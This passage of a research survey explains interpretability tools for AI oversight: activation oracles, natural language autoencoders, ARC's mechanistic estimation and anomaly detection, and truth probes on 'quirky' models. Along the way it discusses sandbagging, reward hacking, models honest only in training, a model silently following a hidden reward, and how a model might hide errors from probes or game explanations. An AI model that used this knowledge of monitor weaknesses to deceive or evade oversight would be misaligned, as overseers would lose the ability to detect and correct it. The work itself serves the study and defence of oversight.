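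The short list of active concepts lets auditors check surprising answers. Llama's refusals of harmful requests usually mention the user's safety. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether the model was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability about half the time. For 48 of the 50 requests, a strongly active concept had a label that mentioned legal contexts. The decoder's answers depended on the same active concepts, so the label is not the independent evidence that Huang and colleagues describe. The label also covers full stops, formal writing and references to future events, so the concept could have been active for other reasons.

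The second example is more convincing. Llama often wrongly ranks 9.11 above 9.9. About 30% of the decoder's outputs mentioned times and dates, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. An earlier study found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error, which shows that the model was using the date information.

### Steinhardt's plan for an oversight model

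Jacob Steinhardt, who worked on both LatentQA and Predictive Concept Decoders, now wants to train a reader on a far larger scale. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) sets out his plan for Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for understanding AI systems. The reader would learn from the results of a huge number of experiments on one model, each a Python program that changes the model's input, activations or weights and measures the effect.

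For example, an overseer may want to know when a model sandbags, meaning it deliberately does worse than it can. The program generates tasks of some type and runs the model on them twice, once with the label "safety eval" and once without it. Another language model rates the answers from 0 to 10. The program then prints whether the label lowered the average rating by more than 1.5 points, followed by the type of task.

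The assistant learns to predict each printed result from the code and earlier results, so the order of printing matters. If the program has just printed that the rating dropped, then to predict the next line the assistant must work out which types of task cause a drop, which is what the overseer wanted to know.

This is Bayesian inference, which means updating the probability of each possible cause in light of a result. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 runs use coding tasks, and that the label lowers the rating in 60 of those runs and in 18 of the other 900. If the rating drops, the assistant should give coding tasks a probability of 60/78, or 77%. Steinhardt hypothesizes that any well-defined question about oversight can take this form.

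The right answers come from running the programs, so Steinhardt says the training data "can never be 'wrong'". The data do correctly record what each program printed, but a drop in another model's ratings may not always mean sandbagging. The choice of inputs also affects the answers. If coding tasks made up only 10 of every 1,000 runs in the example, the probability of a coding task after a drop would be about 23%.

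Transluce hopes to collect around 100,000 programs by having an AI model turn experiments described in research papers into code. Running each program on 10,000 different inputs would produce about a trillion tokens of training data, roughly 15,000 times as many as Karvonen and colleagues used. Transluce would first run smaller tests, starting with single tasks, about 10,000 examples and models with 1–8 billion parameters. It would then train on about 100 tasks at once and check that this beats training on each task alone. Later stages would use up to 10 million examples and models with about 100 billion parameters, and the assistant would have to handle tasks without task-specific training.

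Some behaviours are so rare that an assistant would almost never hit on an example by chance. For these, the plan adds reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. The assistant proposes a distribution Q of prompts x and responses y, and its reward is the average of

log P₀(x) + log P_S(y | x) − log Q(x, y) + λ × Judge(x, y).

The first term favours natural prompts, the second favours responses that the model under study would give, the third favours variety, and the last favours examples that show the behaviour. Steinhardt imagines an assistant looking for cases in which a model spontaneously switches languages. Asking what a Spanish proverb means works better than asking the model to switch, which gets a low score because the switch isn't spontaneous.

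If the assistant finds a type of task on which the model sandbags, the overseer can check this by running an experiment. If the assistant finds nothing, the overseer has to trust that it searched well. The vault is a harder case, because running the predictor again doesn't reveal whether the diamond is really there.

Training on answers that researchers can check by running the model has already worked well on a smaller scale. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an "observer", a new role that researchers trained into Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about what the model's ordinary assistant role did or would do. The researchers score many of the observer's answers against the assistant's actual behaviour. The table shows the average AUROC on five tests, including sycophancy, lying under pressure and reward hacking.

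| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| More capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |

The activation oracle did worse than a model that read only the transcript. The observer has the whole conversation as well as the internal computation, so its lead doesn't come from internals alone. But two larger outside models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that sharing the assistant's weights helps. Sharing weights also means that an overseer has to rely on part of the model under suspicion.

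### How a natural language autoencoder works

All these readers need a question and, at some stage of their training, answers that somebody or something could check. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, propose a reader that needs neither. A good description of an activation should contain enough information for another model to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) therefore has two parts:

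- The activation verbalizer is a copy of the model under study. Its prompt asks it to describe an activation, which replaces a placeholder's embedding, and it writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
- The activation reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads the description and produces an activation of its own at the last token. A learned linear formula then converts this into an estimate of the original.

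*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that the conversion is necessary because the reconstructor's own activation represents its state after reading a description, which differs from the state the researchers want to rebuild.

An NLA is like an SAE that uses English in place of numbered features. Its loss is the average squared error,

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²,

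where h is the original activation, z is the verbalizer's description, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose activations differ from their average by a squared distance of 0.5, and the reconstructions miss by 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

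Nothing in this loss requires the description to make sense to a person. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started with plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as the FVE went up, because the two parts were adapting to each other without any need for readable English. The solution was a warm start:

1. Cut passages of text at random points and record the activation at the last token of each.
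2. Ask Claude Opus 4.5 to read each passage and list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next.
3. Train the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.

This typically gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4. At this stage, the verbalizer imitates Claude's guesses about what another model would be thinking, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

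Reinforcement learning comes next and can correct some of those guesses. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each gets a reward of −‖h − AR(z)‖². If three descriptions give errors of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.3, so training makes the last one more likely and the first one less likely. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions to reduce its own error. Training also penalises the verbalizer if its word choice drifts too far from what it was after the warm start, which discourages codes that only the reconstructor can read.

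By the end of training, the FVE reaches 0.6–0.8. It rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the training adds about the same amount. Outside researchers can repeat the process on small models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) did so on Qwen3-8B with 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. One of its tests uses English essays to see whether descriptions reveal the writer's native language. This information could help a model predict the next word, but a chat model's training probably doesn't teach the model to state it.

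Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions carry information in a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. But a high FVE doesn't show that every claim is true, and descriptions often include invented details. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) observes that developers use the FVE to validate the NLAs they release, though it is the same quantity that training improves.

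Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used five tests with known answers. Scores generally improved over training, but some gains were small. For example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86% on classifying texts.

An auditor may not need a new NLA for every version of a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an NLA trained on the original model explains nearly as much of the variance in lightly fine-tuned copies. Activation oracles also work on fine-tuned copies without further training.

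### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it normally completed the rhyme with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit several times. The experiment then had four steps:

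1. Take the description of the activation at the line break.
2. Change "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" throughout.
3. Run both versions through the reconstructor and subtract, to get Δ = AR(edited) − AR(original). Whatever the two versions have in common largely cancels out.
4. Add this difference to the model's real activation at the line break: h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖, where α sets the strength.

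When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd or incoherent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter most at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may not be reconstructed well.

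The choice of layer seems to matter. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but in Claude Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA read the layer where an earlier study had located the planning.

A push towards "mouse" might make the word more likely whether or not the model had planned its rhyme. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and applied the difference in the same way. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random push. The edit didn't specify odd numbers, so it probably changed something the model used to choose. However,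 the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't reproduce it on Anthropic's public service.

Both experiments show that the reconstructor can turn words into changes that the model responds to. They are weaker evidence that the verbalizer described the activation accurately. Someone who had never seen the activation could guess that a poem about grabbing a carrot would involve a rabbit, write that in a description, and make the same edit.

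### Asking a question or taking a description

The main difference between the readers is where their training answers come from.

| Reader | What it learns to do | Source of the right answers | Can an overseer ask it a question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | Answer questions about hidden instructions | A language model that wrote the instructions | Yes |
| Activation oracle | The same, plus yes-or-no questions and text prediction | Labelled datasets and the text itself | Yes |
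| Predictive Concept Decoder | Predict text, then answer questions about the model's assumptions | The text itself and the model's behaviour | Yes |
| NLA | Describe an activation so that another model can rebuild it | The activation itself, after a warm start on summaries | No |

An NLA is useful when an auditor doesn't know what to ask. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply, even before the reference to vodka in the user's message. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

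It is hard to think of a question that would have led the researchers to this finding. Even if they had asked an oracle whether the model thought the user was Russian, the question would have suggested an answer, so an unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence.

In the vault, by contrast, the overseer needs the answer to one question but can't choose what an NLA describes. The NLA's training rewards descriptions that help reconstruct the whole activation, and whether the diamond is still there may be only a small part of that. A description could leave it out and still score well. At an FVE of 0.7, the reconstruction also misses 30% of the variance, which might include the information about the diamond.

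Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches by taking verbalizers from different points in NLA training and fine-tuning them on LatentQA's questions. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model to reproduce up to 50 tokens of the text preceding an activation, then fine-tuned them on the same questions. This simpler method, called PastLens, resembles the text prediction in activation oracles.

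Every version that started from an NLA answered questions better than a model with no earlier training on activations. But more reinforcement learning didn't reliably help, and a verbalizer with only the warm start sometimes did better than a fully trained one. PastLens often matched the NLA versions and took less computation. After two or three million training examples, though, some PastLens versions gave an attempted reconstruction of the preceding text on one test instead of answering the question.

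Simply rewording the question could change each of these scores by about ten percentage points, so small differences between the methods mean little. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that starting from an NLA isn't currently the most practical way to build a good oracle.

Bauer and colleagues still expect NLAs to be the better starting point eventually. They suggest running an NLA many times on the same activation, finding the topics on which its descriptions agree, and writing training questions about those topics. An oracle could then learn from questions about what the activation contains, without anyone labeling it. But it would also learn any mistakes the descriptions shared.

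## The case for automatically found explanations of whole networks

Activation oracles and NLAs learn from examples, so they may fail on cases unlike any in their training. ARC hopes to avoid this by using a network's weights to explain why the network behaves as it does. The explanation would cover the whole network in full detail and might be far too complicated for any person to follow. A computer would find it and use it to answer questions.

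Paul Christiano set out the current plan in *Returning to ARC* in August 2026. The plan depends on two bets: that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the regularity was.

Christiano thinks such explanations very likely exist. Suppose simulated billiard balls keep gathering on one side of the table, or a search program that should succeed 1% of the time succeeds 99% of the time. Christiano argues that people have eventually explained essentially every surprise of this kind, well enough for their calculations to roughly match the results. On this view, neural networks would differ only in being more complicated.

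Christiano gives less than even odds that finding the explanations will be tractable. Mathematicians both discovered and explained thousands of patterns by hand. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, now finds much more complex behaviour, and Christiano hopes it could find the explanations too. The history of mathematics is mixed evidence for this, since some patterns that anyone can spot took centuries to prove. But the Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't require proofs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers from June 2026, gives an example. If we treat prime numbers as random, we should expect infinitely many pairs that differ by two. ARC would accept such an estimate until somebody pointed out structure that the estimate left out.

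### Predicting averages instead of single runs

ARC conjectures that whatever researchers can learn about a network's average behaviour by running it on random inputs, they should be able to calculate at least as accurately from its structure, with the same amount of computation. This is nearly the opposite of Park's claim that detailed internal data offers no shortcut. Researchers can't do this for large models today. To find out how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of maths problem, they have to run it on many such problems and count the correct answers.

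The two positions conflict less over single runs. ARC would look for a reason why black cells should outnumber white ones in the middle column of Rule 30 and, if it found none, estimate that half are black. It wouldn't try to predict the thousandth cell without running the earlier steps. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) lists the average behaviour of cellular automata among the problems on which researchers could test the conjecture.

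Christiano accepts that a network's behaviour also contains a huge amount of unstructured detail, which an algorithm can capture only gradually, by using more compute. If a disaster depended on such detail, ARC would have no faster way to capture it either.

### The average output of a ReLU unit

A mechanistic estimate is one that somebody deduces from the structure of a computation, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Sampling relies on exactly that assumption. We can compare the two on a single unit with two inputs:

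output = ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂),

where x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The mechanistic estimate takes two steps:

1. A weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers is also Gaussian. This one has mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.
2. ReLU turns the negative half of the curve into zeros, so only the positive half contributes to the average. The mean output is ∫₀^∞ s × e^(−s²/2)/√(2π) ds = 1/√(2π), or about 0.3989.

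We can estimate the same number by running the unit on many random pairs of inputs and averaging the outputs. The output has a standard deviation of 0.584, so the typical error after N samples is 0.584/√N. That is 0.058 after 100 samples, 0.0058 after 10,000 and 0.00058 after a million. Each extra correct digit takes 100 times as many samples, whereas the formula gives the exact value.

The calculation gets harder with a second layer. Suppose another unit subtracts 1 from the first unit's output and applies ReLU again. The true mean is 0.083. A Gaussian input with mean μ and standard deviation σ gives a mean output of

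μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point. If we pretend that the first unit's output is Gaussian, with its correct mean and variance, this formula gives 0.046, little more than half the true value. The real distribution has a pile of zeros and a long tail to the right, and the mean and variance don't capture that shape.

Wu and colleagues at ARC therefore keep track of more numbers, called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. Their method, cumulant propagation, works through a network as follows:

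1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs.
2. At each set of weights, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums.
3. At each ReLU, replace the function with a polynomial that fits it closely, and use this to estimate the cumulants of the outputs up to some maximum order K.
4. After the last layer, report the estimated mean.

A higher K gives a more accurate answer but takes more computation. The answer is also more accurate for wider networks, because each unit adds up many others, and such sums tend to be close to Gaussian. For a random network of width n, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K.

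### One chance in a billion

Sampling has a worse problem with rare events. In the example, we can calculate directly from the bell curve that the weighted sum exceeds 6 about once in a billion draws. A million samples have a 99.9% chance of including no such case, which would give an estimate of zero. If one case did turn up, the estimate would be one in a million, a thousand times too high. Getting within about 10% of the true value takes around 100 billion samples. A widely used AI system could easily process a billion inputs, so a failure this rare would probably happen in use even though no test had found it.

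The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (November 2025) describes a hypothetical program that flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold. Suppose an explanation of the network shows that the conditions are independent and that each holds once in a million cases. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to detect one, but roughly three million runs are enough to estimate each condition's probability separately.

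This estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A wrong explanation can therefore be worse than none, because it produces false confidence about events that nobody can check by testing.

ARC calls its general conjecture the matching sampling principle. Averaging N sampled runs of a network estimates its mean output with an expected squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of the output. The conjecture is that some mechanistic method, given a suitable explanation of the network, can do at least as well in roughly the time those N runs would take. The explanation can't be much larger than the network, and the method must work on average over many variations of the question, so that the explanation can't simply store the answer. ARC hopes to do far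 better than sampling on trained networks because they contain so much structure.

In a stronger version, a second algorithm tracks the training and builds the explanation as the network learns, in about the time that training takes. This would roughly double the cost of producing a model, but ARC considers the extra expense small if it avoids a catastrophe.

### Detecting a diamond that appears for the wrong reason

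A good estimate of an average doesn't tell the overseer whether the diamond is still in the vault. ARC's proposed link between the two is mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for outputs that arise for a different reason from the usual one:

1. Find an explanation of why the predicted footage shows a diamond for ordinary plans. In effect, it would be that the diamond stays on its pedestal and the camera records it.
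2. For each new plan, check whether the same explanation accounts for the diamond in the footage.
3. If the diamond appears for another reason, such as a fake image in front of the camera, flag the plan.

Unlike the human simulator, an anomaly detector could distinguish a real diamond from a perfect fake. It would not need labelled examples of fakes or a translation of the predictor's concepts into human ones. But the overseer would learn less from it than from a direct translator. A flag shows that something unusual produced the image, but not that there was a thief. A harmless change, such as new lighting in the vault, might also trigger a flag.

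ARC would like to use the detector in training. Let C be 1 if an output looks catastrophic and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if an output looks fine for an unusual reason and 0 otherwise. Training would reduce the average of max{C, A}, so a model could no longer get a good score by fooling the cameras. The checks must be good enough that a model can defeat them only by deliberately working out how.

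The idea is much less developed than the work on averages. According to an ARC researcher's June account, nobody has turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture or produced serious evidence for it. Many of the researcher's colleagues are still optimistic, but the idea is "mostly on the back burner" while they try to explain why models perform well at all.

Some evidence suggests that a simpler form of anomaly detection can work. Mallen and colleagues, who trained the "quirky" models that make errors for Bob, also flagged those errors as anomalies with an AUROC of 0.94. Their detector learned what a model's internals normally look like and had no explanation of the network. The result is encouraging for ARC's goal, but it doesn't test ARC's method, and a model that had learned to hide its errors could be much harder to catch.

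Explanations might also help predict when a model will stop being accurate. Christiano's example is a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training, so it looks perfectly honest on the training data. If an explanation of its accuracy included this condition, the estimated accuracy would fall for situations in which the model could tell that training was over, and the overseer would know about the problem before deploying the model.

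A commenter on Christiano's post asked how this would apply to a chess program that sometimes chose to play badly. Christiano replied that the method would give a lower probability of winning in those games, because whatever made the program try would be part of the explanation for its wins. It would never report that the program wasn't trying. Similarly, an overseer could estimate the probability that investigating an incident would uncover something terrible. That probability should jump when a model starts trying to take over. Christiano admitted that this fails if the model takes over in a way that no investigation would reveal, which is the same problem as a faked diamond that fools the camera.

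### Small trained networks and wide random ones

ARC's published results are a long way from any of these uses. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* released a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC had spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence:

| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
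|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full; estimates about as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial; no adequate estimate |

For the 10-parameter network, ARC divided the possible inputs into regions where the output follows a simple linear formula, and checked each region. The calculated error rate, about 1 in 13,000, closely matched the measured one. ARC had to check facts about the weights that would all hold by chance about once in 2⁴⁰ cases, which it calls 40 bits of surprise. Its standard for full understanding is that the surprise be no greater than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights, and for this network the two plausibly match.

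Checking every region isn't practical for deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 432-parameter network, ARC instead tried to work out what individual neurons do. One of the 16 neurons tracks the largest number seen up to the previous step, and others track the largest number with one position left out. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that reached 99% accuracy. But most of the other 11 neurons had dense connections that ARC couldn't make sense of, and it couldn't turn its partial understanding into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

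In the comments on his post, Christiano said that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone". One commenter reported already calculating the 432-parameter model's accuracy from its weights, but the code was private, and the description didn't include the comparison with sampling's computation that ARC's challenge requires. Even if that model has been solved, Llama-2 7B is about 16 million times larger.

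ARC has made more progress on untrained networks with random weights. In 2025 it developed methods for simpler problems, such as estimating the chance that a single random ReLU layer outputs only zeros. Wu and colleagues then tested cumulant propagation on random networks with 256 units per layer. They compared it with sampling at equal compute, using about 17 billion samples to establish the true answers. Their best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10–100 with four. With eight, the versions with the highest K did worse than sampling.

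They also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and high enough accuracy, the method beats sampling by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions. The experiments used ReLU, which is not a polynomial, but the results still followed the predicted pattern.

To estimate the probabilities of rare events, Wu and colleagues gave their method about as much compute as 5,695 samples would use. In networks with four hidden layers, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error below 30%. Sampling with that much compute is worse than guessing zero. The method outperformed every alternative they tried down to probabilities of nearly one in 57 million. The talk *Low probability estimation* also reports that methods using a model's internals beat naive sampling in ARC's earlier work, before the team moved to simpler networks.

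Training weakens these methods. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, the small network learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. They suggest this is because their method has good guarantees only for random weights. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the research to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and extending the methods through training is the inductive step, which Hilton expects to be much harder.

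The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that depth is a problem even for random networks. ARC launched the contest in 2026 to find better methods, with at least $100,000 in prizes, and encourages entrants to use AI. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* describes networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep. Each entry could use about 2.2 trillion operations per network, enough to run the network on roughly 65,000 inputs. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026.

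### Could anyone find the explanations?

ARC doesn't need to find the smallest explanation of a network, which matters because Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a smallest circuit can be NP-complete. ARC's search also wouldn't have to start from a finished network, because it could follow the training that produced it. When a commenter on Christiano's post said that the plan sounded like a bet that P equals NP, Christiano replied that it might well fail, but that this wasn't really related to P versus NP.

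In its June account, ARC explains why understanding a model may require following its training. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs for each input. If a model's weights were scrambled this way, no practical analysis of the finished model could explain it. ARC therefore plans to record each piece of structure as training adds it. An outside auditor who receives only the final weights couldn't do this, so the method might help developers build safer models without helping anyone audit existing ones.

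Another commenter doubted that a model's computation contains the distinctions that matter for alignment. Whether an action serves a person's intentions depends on what they meant, what they had permitted and how it affects others, and even a complete account of the weights doesn't settle those questions. This is a strong objection to deriving human values from a network. It is weaker when the question is whether a diamond is in a vault, though even that needs a definition. In reply to a related comment, Christiano said that ARC was working only on quantities with precise definitions and would turn next to things people can observe. The diamond's presence is a hidden fact, which Christiano would like to define as the cause of certain regularities in what people observe, but he called this "far from a complete story".

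One commenter asked why a model that games its tests wouldn't learn to game the explanation too. Christiano answered that a score based on how the model works, unlike one based on its behaviour in training, could penalise it for what it would do elsewhere. This assumes the explanation captures the relevant mechanism even when the model is trying to hide it, which ARC has yet to demonstrate. Other commenters asked whether the method would work for systems that keep learning after deployment, or for many AI agents interacting over long periods. Christiano's replies don't settle either question.

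Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to make this work with real-world data, and to answer questions about behaviour that sampling can't answer. Counting smaller benefits too, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent of its current value, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

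These are the judgements of one person, who leads the organisation and was recruiting for it. But the plan now includes claims that researchers can test, and Christiano sees a significant probability that, if the plan is going to fail, ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

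## Whether readers trained on checkable questions work on uncheckable ones

Probes and activation oracles need labelled examples that resemble the cases that matter, a need ARC hopes to avoid by explaining a network from its weights. Researchers can label a plan for the vault only if they can tell what happened to the diamond, but they want a reader for the plans where they can't tell. A human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude, passes every test based on human labels. EleutherAI sees a similar danger in ordinary training, where a model rewarded for text that people rate highly may learn to tell plausible stories that nobody can distinguish from the truth.

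Nobody can measure a reader's accuracy on questions without known answers, so researchers train the reader on easy questions and test it on hard ones whose answers they know but held back from training. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeated the best-known experiment of this kind on recurrent networks, an alternative to the transformer. It describes reliable generalisation to uncheckable questions as the main difficulty in eliciting latent knowledge.

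### Right answers from models trained to be wrong

That experiment used the "quirky" models, which answer correctly for Alice and wrongly for Bob. The first version, from December 2023, covered only maths. By the final revision in August 2024, Mallen and colleagues had 12 datasets, including geography, book authors and the sentiment of reviews, and had trained 96 models. The hardest test went as follows:

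1. Sort each dataset by difficulty and take the easiest and hardest quarters.
2. Train a probe on the model's activations for easy Alice questions, labelled with the right answers.
3. Choose a layer by looking only at how well the probe does on easy Alice questions.
4. Apply the probe to hard Bob questions, for which the model outputs Bob's wrong answers.

On Alice prompts, the model outputs the right answer, so the labels don't determine whether the probe learns to detect the right answer or the model's output. Which one it learns depends partly on the layer. The last layers prepare the output, and a probe there can end up giving Bob's answers. In the middle layers, probes usually gave the right answer whatever the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which the probe did nearly as well as at its best layer, measured on questions like those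 it was trained on. An overseer could apply this rule without knowing the answers to any of the hard questions.

They measured success by the share of a gap that the probe recovered:

gap recovered = (probe on Bob − model on Bob) / (model on Alice − model on Bob),

where each term is an AUROC and "model" means the model's own output. Suppose the model scores 0.95 for Alice and 0.15 for Bob, and the probe scores 0.75 on the Bob prompts. The probe has then recovered 0.60/0.80, or 75%, which was the best method's actual average in this test.

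The best method was logistic regression on contrast pairs. In the first version, which used only maths questions, Mallen and colleagues found that a simple difference in means generalised best. The ranking of methods therefore seems to depend on the tasks, which makes it harder for an overseer to choose a method for questions that can't be checked.

The anomaly detector flagged Bob's errors very well, but it had an advantage because every untruthful prompt contained a name that appeared in no normal prompt. Real deception might not come with such an obvious difference.

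Several other features make the task easier than the real one. Fine-tuning taught these models to output the right answer whenever Alice appeared, which favored representing it clearly. A predictor trained only on camera footage has never had to output whether the diamond is there. Producing some of Bob's errors may also require computing the right answer. In the addition task, for example, the obvious way to get the first digit wrong by exactly one is to work out the correct sum and then change it. A model that simulated a mistaken person could skip that step. The training also didn't reward hiding anything from a probe, and the hard questions were of the same kind as the easy ones.

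The experiment does show that probes can avoid learning to detect the model's output even when that output fits their labels perfectly, as the probes in the middle layers mostly did.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

In practice, whether a question is checkable depends partly on money. An expert might need days to determine whether a long program contains a subtle security flaw, while a quick look costs little but is often wrong. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a fixed budget between correct labels, priced at $1 each, and weak labels, priced at $0.10 each. A small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, supplied the weak labels. They fine-tuned a stronger model, Llama-3 8B, on the weak labels first and the correct ones afterwards, and tested it on yes-or-no versions of common-sense and reading questions.

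With a budget of $257, the best results came when nine labels in ten were weak. Ten labels then cost 9 × $0.10 + $1 = $1.90, so the money buys about 1,350 labels, of which 135 are correct. Spending everything on correct labels would buy 257, too few to teach the model the task. Spending everything on weak ones would buy 2,570, but after the first thousand or so, more of them help less than a few correct ones would. The best mix changes with the budget:

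| Budget | Weak labels | Correct labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 650 | 0 | 70% |
| $257 | about 1,220 | about 135 | 77% |
| $1,025 | about 420 | about 980 | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0 | about 4,100 | 87% |

Fine-tuning with two weakly labeled example questions in the prompt gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning without them at the same cost, by five points at $65 and one point at $4,097.

Larger models needed fewer labels. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, 256 to 1,024 correct labels drew out most of what Llama-3 70B knew but didn't work reliably on the 8B version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten labels, though Mallen and Belrose warn that OpenAI's fine-tuning service may have helped. If the trend continues, an auditor might need to pay experts for only a few dozen careful judgements on each question.

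But the auditor has to be able to buy those judgements. When a perfect fake hides whether the diamond is still there, correct labels aren't available at any price, so the auditor has only weak ones. The weak labels in this study were also better than "weak" suggests, because the small model that produced them had learned from 8,000 correct answers. The small model's mistakes may also differ from a person's. A strong model can average out scattered errors, but if every good fake fools people, their errors form a pattern that the model can learn.

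### Harder questions and other subjects

Tests on ordinary models, which nobody had trained to be quirky, gave mixed results, with the better ones on factual recall. Using Llama-3.1-8B, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on MMLU, where they generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) tested the same model and two others, and also found that probes transferred between datasets of factual questions. But between different kinds of task, the truth directions were largely unrelated and the probes failed.

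In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) varied the difficulty of statements while keeping the subject the same. The easiest were like "The city of Paris is in France." Harder ones added a negation, joined two facts or required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A separate series used sums with one, two or three operations.

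In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the easiest statements was almost perfect on new statements of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10 it almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, with an AUROC close to 0. It had learned a feature that correlates with truth in positive sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. For the quirky models, it worked to choose the earliest layer where the probe does well on familiar questions, but that rule would have picked one of the bad layers here.

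On counting questions, probes trained on short lists failed on longer ones at every layer. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the activations did contain information about the answer. The first probe had learned the wrong direction from the easier questions. An overseer should fear this failure, because one who can check only the easier questions couldn't train the second probe. The failures began with lists of three, apparently because the model can handle two cities by checking each fact separately, without counting.

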